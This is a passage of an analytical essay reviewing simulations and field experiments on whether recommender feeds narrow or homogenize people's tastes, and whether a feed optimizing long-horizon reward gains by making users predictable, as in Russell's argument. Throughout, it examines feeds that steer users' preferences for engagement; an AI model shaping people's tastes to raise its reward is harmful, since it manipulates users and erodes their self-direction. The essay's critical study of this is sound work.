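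The study tested four common kinds of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched the items' tags to the user's record, and one used the choices of the user's friends. The fourth, matrix factorization, inferred a few hidden dimensions of taste from all users' choices. The study compared these with a random recommender and an ideal one based on how much each user would actually enjoy every item.

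Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen, a ratio called the Jaccard index. If two users have each chosen 100 items, the index is 20/180, or 0.11, when 20 of the items are the same, and 40/160, or 0.25, when 40 are. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

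When each recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly too much at first, then returned to the ideal level of overlap. When the recommenders were retrained after each of 90 rounds, all but the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal level. The excess kept growing, without a matching increase in how much users enjoyed their choices. Randomly paired users also became more alike than they should have been, with the popularity recommender having the largest effect and the one that matched tags the smallest.

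Some users lost more than others. Those who benefited less from the recommendations generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a model with only a few dimensions of taste describes them badly.

The paper concludes that retraining leads users to consume "a more narrow range of items", but its measure, the Jaccard index, doesn't show this for any one person. Every simulated user picked one new item per round, so after 100 rounds each had chosen 100 different items. Those items may have been more similar in kind, but the Jaccard index can't detect that. The simulation therefore gives good evidence that retraining homogenizes users' choices, but hardly any that it narrows the range of each user's choices.

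Chaney and colleagues also give a reason to think that this homogenizing was a mistake that did not benefit the recommenders. In a preliminary trial, they reweighted the training data to account for what the recommender had shown people. Users then enjoyed their choices more, and those choices overlapped less. A company that wanted satisfied users would have good reason to make this correction, though it would lose something by doing so if its feed benefited from making people predictable.

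### When watching changes the taste

Ruth's tastes stayed fixed in the first example, but the same loop can change them if she comes to like what she watches. Her taste might start at 0.5 on a scale from 0, where she wants only football, to 1, where she wants only cookery, and each video might move it a tenth of the way towards that video's subject. Once nine videos in ten are about cookery, her taste drifts towards 0.9 and reaches about 0.76 after ten evenings. She would then choose cookery about three times in four, even from a screen divided evenly between the two subjects.

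This is a real change of preference, but the feed produced it without planning it or optimizing for later reward. The case satisfies only one premise of Russell's argument, that the system's choices change what the person wants.

Lankireddy and colleagues analysed a loop of this type mathematically. Their recommender is a bandit algorithm that estimates each user's taste from feedback and treats that taste as fixed, although in their model every recommendation pulls the taste towards the recommended item. Under certain conditions, the algorithm still learned what people liked. Where people's tastes ended up depended heavily on how much the algorithm explored. When it tries many things, it pulls a person's taste in different directions, and the pulls partly cancel out. Lankireddy and colleagues found that an algorithm that sticks to its best guess, and so pulls the same way every time, can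 polarize its users.

In this model, exploration helps a feed learn a person's tastes and helps prevent the feed from narrowing them. A company that cuts back on exploration to earn more in the short term might therefore narrow its users' preferences, even if it has no interest in what those preferences become.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, added confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever agrees with what one already likes. In their model, each item has a match score s with the user's taste, where s is positive for a good match and negative for a bad one. Leaving aside a term for general leniency, the chance that she responds well to the item is

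(1 + s)^β / ((1 + s)^β + (1 − s)^β)

where β is the strength of the bias. With a fairly good match of 0.5, she responds well 75 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 96 per cent of the time if β is 3. With a fairly bad match of −0.5, the figures are 25 and 4 per cent. A good response moves her taste towards the item and a bad one moves it away.

The model was run on data from two websites, including Ciao, which had 7,375 users and 105,114 items in 28 categories. On the Ciao data, the range of categories in people's recommendations shrank over time, while the share of recommendations that closely matched their tastes rose. Socially connected users generally became more alike. More personalized recommendations were more accurate and less varied throughout.

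Tang and colleagues also offer a proof that these outcomes are inevitable, but their mathematics doesn't support a claim that strong. The proof covers the case with no leniency and no influence from friends. In that case, their equation for how tastes change doesn't depend on how personalized the recommendations are, so random recommendations would change tastes in the same way. The change depends instead on the make-up of the catalogue. A user's interest in a category grows each round by a percentage that depends on how many items the category contains. If cookery has the most videos, everyone with some interest in cookery gradually shifts towards it. If every subject has the same number of videos, all of a user's interests grow at the same rate, and two users with different tastes stay as different as they began.

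The convergence in the proof comes from people's bias acting on an uneven catalogue, and a library or television channel with the same uneven stock would have the same effect. The simulations are better evidence that personalization has an effect of its own, although they too assume a rule for how tastes change.

Tang and colleagues tried four remedies, all of which made recommendations less accurate. When tastes were fixed, by contrast, the correction helped users. If narrowing makes recommendations more accurate, a company that sees its accuracy rising has no obvious reason to look for the cause.

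### One person's range and everybody's

A recommender can widen the range of things each person consumes while concentrating overall consumption on a few popular items. Suppose one viewer watches only cookery, another only football and a third only gardening. The feed introduces all three to true crime, and they now split their time equally between it and their old subject. Each person watches two subjects instead of one, but true crime now makes up half of all viewing, whereas before no subject had more than a third. Fleder and Hosanagar showed in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) that recommenders can have both effects, because they often push people towards products that are new to them but the same for everyone.

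Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, built a simulation from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. In it, recommendations broadened individual customers' purchases, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, but concentrated total demand on fewer products. Whether customers' purchases became more alike depended on the recommender.

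*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, compared eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music site Last.fm. At each choice, a simulated user either took something from a list of 20 recommendations or chose for herself. The chance that she used the list, called the adoption rate, was set at 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent. The simulation covered two years, and the recommender retrained every month.

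To measure diversity, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when someone consumes every item on her record equally often, and it approaches 1 when nearly all her consumption goes to a few of them. They applied the same measure to the whole population's consumption. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the results at the end of the two years changed as follows:

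| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Size after filtering | 1,021 users, 1,448 items | 366 users, 9,254 artists |
| Each person's consumption | Slightly more even for most recommenders | Much more even for all recommenders |
| Everybody's consumption together | Usually more concentrated, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.71 to 0.95 in one case | Little change |
| Similarity between users | More than doubled for three recommenders | Rose by at most about 15 per cent |

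SpectralCF, a recommender that finds broad patterns in the network linking users to items, showed the steepest rise in concentration on Amazon. When the share of choices that users took from its lists rose from 20 to 80 per cent, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36 per cent. Purchases of every other item that Barlacchi and colleagues tracked fell, including an 86 per cent drop for electrical outlets. SpectralCF was also one of the three recommenders that more than doubled the similarity between users.

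On Last.fm, ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items similar to those the user already has, made listeners very slightly less alike. It also introduced new listeners to obscure artists. Barlacchi and colleagues partly attribute the difference between Last.fm and Amazon to sparse data. Last.fm has many more artists than the filtered Amazon data has items, and far fewer users, so people's histories overlap little even before any recommendations.

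The same algorithm can double the similarity between shoppers but barely change the similarity between listeners, so the claim that recommenders in general make people more alike is too broad. Predicting the effect on a video site would require knowing both the algorithm and the ratio of videos to viewers.

More even consumption doesn't always mean new interests. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, the number of people listening to each artist hardly changed. Listeners divided their time more equally among artists they already played.

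#### Did each person's range shrink over time?

Barlacchi and colleagues then followed the simulated users month by month. At every adoption rate, each person's consumption became steadily less even over the two years. With greater reliance on recommendations, consumption started out more even but still became less so. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Gini coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6 among people who ignore recommendations and from 0.3 to 0.5 among people who follow them. Both groups have narrowed, but to judge the recommendations one should compare the groups on the same date. At every date the followers have the wider range, which favours the recommendations.

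Barlacchi and colleagues also tested an adoption rate of zero. A decline among users who never take a recommendation must have another cause, probably the rule for independent choices. These users drew 40 per cent of their options from their own past favourites and another 40 per cent from popular items, which would tend to concentrate their choices even without a recommender.

The measure can also mislead. If Ruth has watched ten cookery videos and ten football videos, her Gini coefficient is 0. If she then tries gardening, running, old films and tool repair once each, it rises to 0.5, because her viewing is now spread unevenly over six subjects. By this measure her viewing has become less diverse, although she has now tried three times as many subjects. Simulated users who kept sampling new things over two years could show the same rise.

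Over the same two years, Amazon users became markedly more alike, and more so when they relied more on recommendations, while Last.fm users became very slightly less alike. The increase in similarity among Amazon users is the simulation's firmest result because it appears both over time and in the comparison between adoption rates.

Neither simulation provides much evidence about preferences. The simulated people choose by fixed rules based on popularity, past purchases and the recommended list, and none of these rules represents someone coming to like a different kind of thing.

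### Films, shops and songs

Studies of real people can measure what a recommender shows them, what they choose, or what they prefer. Only changes in preferences bear directly on Russell's claim, and preferences are the hardest of the three to observe.

MovieLens is a film-recommendation site run by the GroupLens research laboratory. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui and their co-authors used its long-term records to study whether the films the site recommends to a person become more alike as the person rates more films, and whether the films the person watches do too. GroupLens set out these two questions in *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity* (2014). The researchers used tags that users had attached to films to measure how similar the films were. They compared people who took the site's recommendations with people who didn't, at the beginning and end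 of their rating histories.

The recommended films became only slightly more alike. People who watched what the site recommended narrowed less than those who didn't, and they gave their films higher ratings.

The first result concerns exposure and the second concerns choices. The ratings come closer to preferences, but people rated only the films they had decided to watch, so higher ratings may only mean that they had picked better. People also chose whether to follow recommendations. Those who did may have been more curious to begin with, and that, rather than the recommender, could explain why they narrowed less.

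Lankireddy and colleagues cite the MovieLens study in support of their theory that insistent recommendations narrow people's tastes, but it supports the theory only in part. The slight narrowing of the recommendations is consistent with it. However, the theory also implies that recommendations pull people's tastes towards themselves, so people who followed them should have narrowed more than those who didn't, and the study found the opposite. The theory could still be right if the followers were unusual people, or if MovieLens explored widely enough for its pulls in different directions to cancel out.

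A randomized experiment avoids the problem that people choose whether to follow recommendations. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) describes one at a large North American retailer, with more than 1.1 million users and about 82,000 products. Compared with no recommendations, collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought", made sales less diverse across a wide range of product categories. The effect was larger when the system learned from purchases than when it learned from page views.

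That difference is consistent with the loop. Someone may look at dozens of products before buying one, so purchase records are likely to contain fewer obscure products than viewing records. A system that learns from purchases has less data on those products and recommends the popular ones again.

Here "diversity" refers to how sales are shared among products, not to the variety in one customer's basket. *Impact of Recommender Systems*, an earlier conference paper by Lee and Hosanagar on field experiments, reported that collaborative filtering led individuals to discover and buy a greater variety of products, but pushed them towards the same popular titles. The simulated Amazon customers of 2025 behaved the same way. A retailer that makes such recommendations can more easily guess what a new customer will buy, even though each existing customer is buying a wider range of products.

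These experiments measured people's choices, which can change even if their tastes don't. A customer who buys a popular title because it appears on the page may only have learned that it exists.

More recent field evidence is also mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite Yitong Wang and co-authors' 2024 field experiment on how people search for products as evidence that recommendations can steer individuals towards more uniform sets of items. People search before they choose, so this result, like the others, does not show what the shoppers preferred.

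One way to learn more about people's preferences is to look at what they do where the recommender isn't choosing for them. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalized recommendations also affected what people streamed in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. Fixed tastes like Ruth's in the first example would not produce this effect, because her choices returned to an even split as soon as the screen did. The Spotify listeners kept something from the recommendations, which could have been a new taste, a new habit or just the name of a programme they hadn't heard of.

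To test whether personalized feeds narrow people's tastes or only limit what they know about, researchers could randomly assign people to a personalized or a varied feed for several months, then give everyone the same list of options with the same descriptions. If the people from the personalized feed still chose from a narrower range, lack of information would be a poor explanation. Repeating the test a few months after switching off the feeds would help distinguish a lasting preference from a habit that fades.

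Even if the change lasted, its cause would be unclear, because the loop can narrow tastes without any incentive to do so, as in the drift towards cookery. To connect the change with Russell's argument, the researchers would also have to vary the time horizon of the feed's objective and find that feeds with longer horizons narrow people's tastes more.

### Are extreme people easier to predict?

In his account of politics, Russell claims both that people with extreme views are easier to predict and that feeds push people towards such views. The first claim could be true even if the second were false.

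Whether extreme people are easier to predict depends on what the feed has to predict. Suppose a moderate clicks on one in five political posts from either side, while a partisan clicks on two in five posts from her own side and one in twenty from the other. If the feed shows a left-wing post beside a right-wing one, and each user chooses one in proportion to those click rates, the moderate is equally likely to choose either, while the partisan chooses her own side's post eight times in nine.

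Now suppose the feed shows one post at a time, half of them from each side, and has to predict whether the user will click. The best guess is always that she won't, which is right 80 per cent of the time for the moderate and 77.5 per cent for the partisan, so the partisan is slightly harder to predict. She is still worth more to a feed that knows which side she is on, because her stronger taste lets it get two clicks from every five posts, compared with one from the moderate.

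People with moderate politics can also be predictable. A person who reads only one centrist newspaper is as easy to predict as any partisan. A proper test would compare the errors of a platform's own model for users with different political positions. It would need equally long records for everyone, since heavy users are easier to predict whatever their politics.

Some theoretical work links opinions moving towards one side with recommendations becoming easier to make. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022) in which people agree more strongly with content that fits their current beliefs and reject content that doesn't. Once the system has identified which kind of content such a person likes, keeping its losses low is trivial. In another model they describe, by Rossi and co-authors (2021), making news recommendations less random makes the algorithm more effective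 and polarizes opinions.

These models make Russell's link plausible, but they assume how people respond to what they read. If real people sometimes react against a repetitive feed or get bored with it, the link could weaken or disappear.

### Do feeds make people more extreme?

Barlacchi and colleagues say the large studies of political content reached opposite conclusions. They cite Guess and co-authors (2023), who found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, and Ribeiro and co-authors (2020), whose audit of YouTube found that chains of recommendations increased exposure to extreme content.

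The two findings are compatible because one concerns attitudes and the other concerns exposure. Like the reports of jogging videos leading to ultramarathons, the audit supports an early step in Russell's account, that recommendations can lead towards extremes. The later step is that people move in the same direction, and the finding on attitudes is evidence against this happening quickly.

The lack of a short-term effect counts less against the slow effect that Russell describes. If a person's views moved a fiftieth of the remaining distance to an extreme each week, they would cover about 8 per cent of the original distance in a month and 65 per cent in a year. A month-long experiment could easily miss the change after a month, though the change after a year would be obvious to anyone who knew her. The lack of a short-term effect is still some evidence against Russell, because it may mean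 that there is no change at all.

Barlacchi and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Levy (2021) as showing that algorithmic exposure to news can amplify polarization. They note that in other studies of news recommendation, the effects depended on people's existing leanings and the system's design. If so, an average over all users could hide opposite movements in different groups. In the political simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, left-leaning and right-leaning users moved apart, and their average position would have shown almost no change.

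Even good evidence that feeds make people more extreme would not show that this happens because the feeds are optimizing for predictability. Angry posts may get more immediate clicks, in which case a feed that optimized only for those clicks would show them, and any change in the reader would be a side effect. An experiment on Russell's full claim would have to track people's views and the feed's errors in predicting their clicks over the same months, and check whether the errors fell most for the people whose views moved furthest.

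## Are predictable users worth more to a platform?

A platform earns from a user only while she keeps coming back. Better predictions raise the reward from each visit, but a person with narrow tastes may get bored or run out of new things to see, and then visit less or leave.

Suppose Ruth brings in £10 a month with her present tastes and has a 2 per cent chance of leaving each month. On average she stays for 50 months, so she is worth £500 to the platform. With narrower tastes she would bring in £12 a month, because the feed would show her fewer posts that don't interest her, but her chance of leaving each month would rise to 3 per cent. She would then be worth £400.

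A system that discounts later rewards might still prefer Ruth with narrower tastes. With a monthly discount factor of γ, she is worth 12/(1 − 0.97γ) with narrow tastes and 10/(1 − 0.98γ) with her present ones, so the narrow tastes are worth more whenever γ is below about 0.97. A longer horizon always strengthened the case for changing Ruth in the earlier examples, where she never left, but a long enough horizon weakens it once she can leave.

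How much a predictable user is worth also depends on how the platform charges. If Ruth pays a flat monthly fee, a better-chosen song adds revenue only if it helps to keep her as a subscriber, whereas on a platform funded by advertising, every extra song she plays brings in revenue.

### Broad and narrow listeners on Spotify

The most detailed public figures on which users stay come from the music service Spotify. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, gave each song a position in a mathematical space where songs that often share a playlist lie close together. They then measured how similar a listener's songs were, on average, to the centre of all her listening. They call a listener a specialist if her songs cluster tightly and a generalist if they are spread out.

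One study took tens of millions of subscribers who were active in July 2018 and checked a year later who had left, comparing people who had played similar numbers of songs. Among the least active, specialists left at a rate 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, and generalists at 5 points above it. Among highly active listeners, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below. Generalists on the free version were also more likely to subscribe later. The most active generalists did so at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points for the most active specialists.

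Anderson and colleagues report only how far each group's rate of leaving differs from the average. If the average were 20 per cent a year, 23 per cent of active specialists and 13 per cent of active generalists would leave each year. A specialist would then have to bring in about 77 per cent more each year than a generalist to be worth as much, although both pay a subscription.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and suggest that listening broadly and staying on the service may both be signs of an engaged music lover. Breadth is also a fairly lasting trait. Listeners' scores correlated at 0.72 between neighbouring months and 0.56 a year apart, so generalists may differ from specialists in other lasting ways that affect whether they stay. The subscription figures have another possible explanation. Spotify's free version limits skips and on-demand song choice,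 and a listener who likes to move between styles has more to gain by paying to remove those limits.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment, which supports the other side of the argument. For one week, 540,000 users of the free version who opened certain playlists got the songs ordered by general popularity, by similarity to their own taste, or by a trained model's predictions. Specialists played 25.66 per cent more songs when the order was based on similarity rather than popularity, and generalists played 10.03 per cent more.

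Knowing someone's taste seems to be worth more when the taste is narrow. Ordering by similarity caused the gain within each group, but the experiment did not randomize people's tastes, so the gap between the groups may reflect another difference between them. A larger percentage gain also doesn't make specialists more valuable, because they may still play fewer songs. If specialists had played 8 songs under the popularity ranking and generalists 10, ordering by similarity would have raised these numbers to about 10 and 11.

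### More listening and less variety

In Spotify's podcast experiment, personalization raised listening and lowered variety at the same time, which people sometimes take as evidence that narrower users listen more. Holtz and co-authors studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, each saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the ten, based mainly on the music they had played. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

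The personalized shelf raised podcast streams by 28.90 per cent. All of the increase came from people who would otherwise not have played any podcast. Those who would have listened either way played an estimated 0.082 fewer podcasts each.

Among people who played at least one podcast, those in the personalized group played a less varied mix of categories, with entropy 11.51 per cent lower. Holtz and co-authors call this difference non-causal because the personalized shelf also changed who became a listener, and someone trying a first podcast has had little chance to show variety. When they included everyone, assigning zero entropy to people who played nothing, entropy was 21.16 per cent higher in the personalized group.

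They therefore separately estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found that personalization lowered the entropy of their listening by 0.070. This estimate is causal if age, gender and length of membership account for the relevant differences between these people and the rest. If it is right, personalization narrowed these people's listening without making them listen more. The two main findings mostly describe different people, and they give little support to the idea that people who listen more narrowly are worth more to a platform.

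In the eleven weeks after the test, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. This happened even in the parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, so the recommendations' effect on listeners was mostly temporary. Two weeks of exposure is short, and Spotify also took the shelf down for a while, so people were shown fewer podcasts. Still, if changes fade this quickly, a platform should not give up much to produce them.

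### What platforms gain by trying new things

If people get bored or run out of material, a platform should lose users when it offers them less. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users of one of the largest short-video platforms for four weeks. They counted satisfied daily users, meaning people who came that day and were predicted, based on satisfaction surveys, to have had a good experience. This count fell further when they hid more of the catalogue, and the loss grew over time.

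This is causal evidence that a platform loses satisfied users when it offers fewer videos, and that a short test understates the loss. A viewer who lost interest in most subjects would also have fewer videos left to enjoy. But the comparison is imperfect because hiding videos at random removes some of a person's favourites, while narrowing her interests leaves her all the videos on the subject she still likes.

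In another experiment, Su and colleagues changed how the platform ranked videos. The usual system ordered them by its best estimates of how people would respond. The new system used a form of Thompson sampling for one of those estimates, the chance that a person would finish a video, so videos for which this estimate was uncertain sometimes ranked first. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded well to 1.25 per cent more topics. Su and colleagues think that new interests explain part of the gain, but the new system also favoured recent videos, which people on that service like, so broader interests may not be the reason.

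Later work aimed at people's interests directly. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) reports that recommending subjects users had never engaged with broadened their interests while the number of users grew. A follow-up, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), explains that older exploration methods may fall short because they learn from how people have already moved between interests on the platform, so they stay inside the feedback loop.

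The newest published gains in breadth are tiny. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model described each user's current and possible interests. The number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04 per cent, and the number of people with several lasting topics rose by 0.03 per cent. Exploratory items reached users about 41 per cent less often than items matching known interests, but people were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch them once shown. The ranking system may have let through only the most promising exploratory items, so the higher watch rate doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer novelty.

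At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the system in *ConAlign* (2026) raised the number of daily users by 0.069 per cent and the number of subjects in which a user showed a clear interest over a week by 0.097 per cent. *NEXT* (2026) reports a test on a video platform with about 100 million users, in which watch time rose by 0.53 per cent and the number of different videos shown rose by 0.51 per cent. The added variety could be a result of heavier use rather than its cause. Someone who watches 0.53 per cent longer will see more videos even if the mix stays the same, and someone who opens an app more often has more chances to show an interest.

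A failed health campaign shows more clearly how a feed can gain by departing from its usual predictions. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. The platform made a random group of users more likely to see these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their total use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the promotion ended.

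Luo and colleagues argue that the feed had shown some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the feed then showed them more. On this account, the platform gained by learning what users already liked. Some users may also have acquired a taste for celebrities from the clips, which would be steering, though unplanned. In either case, the feed had been earning less than it could because it relied on its existing estimates of people's tastes.

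Learning can raise use on a mature platform too. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared Netflix's recommender as it stood in February 2025 with the version the company kept improving over the next 60 days, in an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers. The improved version raised total viewing and shifted viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

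Aridor and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A recommender that can't predict whether someone would like a lesser-known title recommends a hit instead. As it gets better at using limited data, it can offer more people the title they would like best. The study counts titles across all subscribers, so it doesn't show whether any one person's viewing became broader. It does suggest that Netflix could still earn more by learning people's existing tastes. Each improvement in learning them leaves the company less to gain from making those tastes more predictable.

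### When variety stops helping

More variety isn't always better for a platform. Suppose that the feed takes Ruth's subjects in turn, and that she tires of a subject but recovers with time. A video earns half of the full reward if she watched the same subject the evening before, three-quarters if she watched it two evenings ago, seven-eighths if three, and so on. More subjects keep each one fresh, but they also make it harder to judge which one will suit her tonight. With invented figures for how often the feed gets this right, the rewards are:

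| Subjects Ruth likes | Reward from a suitable video | Chance that the video suits her | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 90% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 80% | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.49 |

The feed earns most when she likes three subjects, so it would gain by narrowing her tastes if she started with six and broadening them if she started with one.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) uses the term "exploration saturation" for the point at which more exploration stops helping a user and may start to put her off. It treats this point as different for each person. A platform that pushes novelty equally on everyone would therefore give some people too much and others too little.

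### When buyers are alike

Economists have asked a similar question about whole markets. Johnson and Myatt (2006), in *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design*, showed that a seller's profit is often highest when buyers are either very alike or very different in what they would pay, and lower in between.

Suppose a seller offers a film to 100 people at a single price, supplying it costs nothing, and people would pay £10 on average. If everybody would pay exactly £10, the seller charges £10 and earns £1,000. If half would pay £7 and half £13, the seller can earn £700 by charging £7 and selling to everyone, or £650 by charging £13 and selling to half. If half would pay £20 and the rest nothing, the seller charges £20 and earns £1,000. The seller earns least when buyers disagree mildly, and earns more by selling to a mass market when they agree or to a niche when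 they disagree strongly.

The result is about differences between buyers, not whether any one buyer is predictable, and in the example nobody's valuation ever changes. At most it applies to homogenizing people, and it gives no general reason to do that, since a seller whose buyers already differ a good deal might earn more if they differed further.

The lower profit from the middle group also depends on the seller charging everyone the same price. A seller who knew what each person would pay, and could charge them that amount, would earn £1,000 from each of the three groups. A personalized feed is more like this seller than a cinema is, because it can offer each person something different. It therefore has less to gain from everyone liking the same film.

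### How far ahead do deployed systems look?

Changing someone can be an investment only if the feed's training or testing counts the later reward. Companies have published few details, but their papers describe several different time horizons for reward.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that Pinterest, a site where people save and revisit pictures, trained to predict whether a person will return to a saved item within one day or seven. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent. The training counts returns to saved items, so it would reward a change in someone's tastes only if the change brought that person back to the saved item within a week.

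*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou trained on the continuing value of the relationship between a viewer and the creator of a video or live stream. The company tested it on its short-video feed in late 2024, with a fifth of users in the treatment group. Watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent.

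This is the closest published match to the long-horizon feed in Russell's argument. A viewer who keeps returning to the same few authors is easier to predict, and a system that earns reward from lasting attachments has a reason to create them. But the reported gains are in use and retention, which don't show whether viewers' tastes narrowed, or whether the system gained from better predictions rather than from people enjoying familiar authors more. The word "lifelong" also doesn't specify how heavily the system discounts later reward.

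Other systems are designed around only the next response. Su and colleagues write that many recommenders learn from immediate reactions such as clicks, viewing time and purchases. Even their exploring system learned to predict only whether a person would finish the current video. In their mathematical model, each visit is a new draw from the population of users, so a recommendation has no effect on what anyone wants later. At Spotify, the trained model in the playlist experiment learned from whether people finished songs, and the podcast model predicted which shows people would follow.

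A system can respond to changing preferences without explicitly representing them. If training credits a recommendation with what the user does over the following months, it also credits any effect the recommendation had on her tastes.

Companies also look ahead when they decide which algorithm to keep, and the length of their tests can affect that decision. Su and colleagues say that ordinary experiments on exploration often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one, because the benefits take a long time to appear. A company that relied on such experiments would tend to reject exploration and keep the narrower feed. On YouTube, tests of a system that balances exploration against familiarity ran for what the company considers a long period, according to *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024). Netflix's comparison ran for 60 days, after the company had tested each change separately.

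### Which horizon narrows people most?

At the start of this section, Ruth brought in £10 a month with her present tastes and £12 with narrower ones, but was more likely to leave if her tastes were narrow. Suppose that narrowing them also costs the feed £5 in the first month, because it has to show her things she doesn't yet want. The two courses are then worth:

| Monthly discount factor γ | Leave her tastes alone | Narrow them |
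|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 | £7 |
| 0.5 | £19.60 | £18.30 |
| 0.9 | £84.70 | £89.50 |
| 0.99 | £335.60 | £297.30 |

Narrowing increases the feed's reward only when the discount factor γ is between about 0.66 and 0.96. In that range, future reward counts enough for the feed to benefit from better predictions, but not enough to give full weight to the risk that the user leaves. A system trained or tested over weeks could also benefit from better predictions while underweighting that risk, if boredom takes months to drive people away.

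If narrowing costs nothing, as when it comes from the feedback loop of retraining, even a myopic feed earns more from the narrower Ruth, £12 rather than £10, so it has no incentive to resist the loop. A feed with γ = 0.99 does have an incentive to resist it. If her tastes had already narrowed, that feed could give up as much as £33 to broaden them again and still earn more overall.

All of this depends on whether narrow tastes make people leave, and the strongest figures suggesting that they do are Spotify's correlations. The experiments on exploration also support this, but they changed what people saw rather than their tastes. To settle the question, a platform would have to vary the breadth of its recommendations at random for a year or more and record who stays. Anderson and colleagues warn that even this could mislead, because a varied selection can be anything from carefully chosen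 to random, and a badly chosen one would drive people away for reasons other than its variety.

If variety keeps people on a platform, Russell's premise that a predictable person yields more reward holds for a single evening but can fail over several years. A feed optimized over a very long horizon could then earn more reward by steering people towards broader tastes, even though that would make them harder to predict.

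## Is it wrong to make a person predictable, and what would prevent it?

Narrowing Ruth's tastes may lose a platform money, but that doesn't settle whether it would wrong her, and her own satisfaction may not settle it either. Suppose a feed has reduced her six interests to cookery, and she enjoys watching it every evening. Several writers argue that she would still have a complaint, though they disagree about what she has lost.

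### What a satisfied person can lose

The business scholar Shoshana Zuboff, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, traces the problem to Google around 2001. Until then, the company had used records of people's searches to improve its search engine for them. Under pressure from investors, it began using the records to match advertisements to users. Its paying customers were advertisers, who in Zuboff's account were buying predictions of what people would do. Companies then competed to make more accurate predictions, which led them to collect more data, then more varied and intimate data, and finally to change behaviour, because the surest way to predict it is "to intervene at its source and shape it". Her examples include timing a "buy" button to the rise in a runner's endorphins, and steering players of Pokémon Go towards shops and bars that had paid for visitors.

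She says the main harm is that people lose self-direction, because companies take over decisions people used to make themselves, usually without people noticing. She also objects that people become a means to someone else's profit.

Her examples support these charges better than they support the claim about prediction. A bar gains from a Pokémon Go player who walks in, whether or not anyone could have predicted the visit. A drugstore chain's chief data scientist described methods that might get 5 per cent of people to do something they otherwise wouldn't. If no customers would have done it before, the methods have made customers slightly harder to predict.

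Predictability can expose a person to exploitation no matter who caused it. Suppose Ruth pays £4 a month for a cookery magazine, and the publisher can predict that she would keep subscribing at up to £6. If it raises her price to £6, she pays £24 more a year, although the magazine suits her just as well as before. If the publisher had been less sure that she would stay, it might have left the price at £4.

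The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger are more concerned with the kind of life a predictable person leads. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, they compare people with "simple machines", which are programmed and fully predictable. If people in some environment consistently behave like simple machines, they say, we may need to examine the environment. Frischmann gives a small example in *Reversing Turing*. Annoyed by a flood of birthday greetings on Facebook, he changed the date on his profile to a random one in midsummer, and on that date the greetings poured in again. Most of the senders didn't know his real birthday and were responding automatically to a prompt, which made their behaviour easy to predict without changing anything they liked.

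Frischmann and Selinger argue that satisfied people can still lose something. They start from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates any life a person might want, but change the offer so that life on the machine would feel exactly like the life the person would have had off it. Anyone who cared only about how life feels should be willing to choose between the two by tossing a coin. They expect most people to refuse, because people value free will. They then imagine a system covering the whole Earth that keeps everyone as happy as possible at the lowest cost. The cheapest way, they suggest, is to shape people's tastes and expectations so that they are very easy to satisfy. People would lose control over their lives and the chance to pursue different ideas of a good life.

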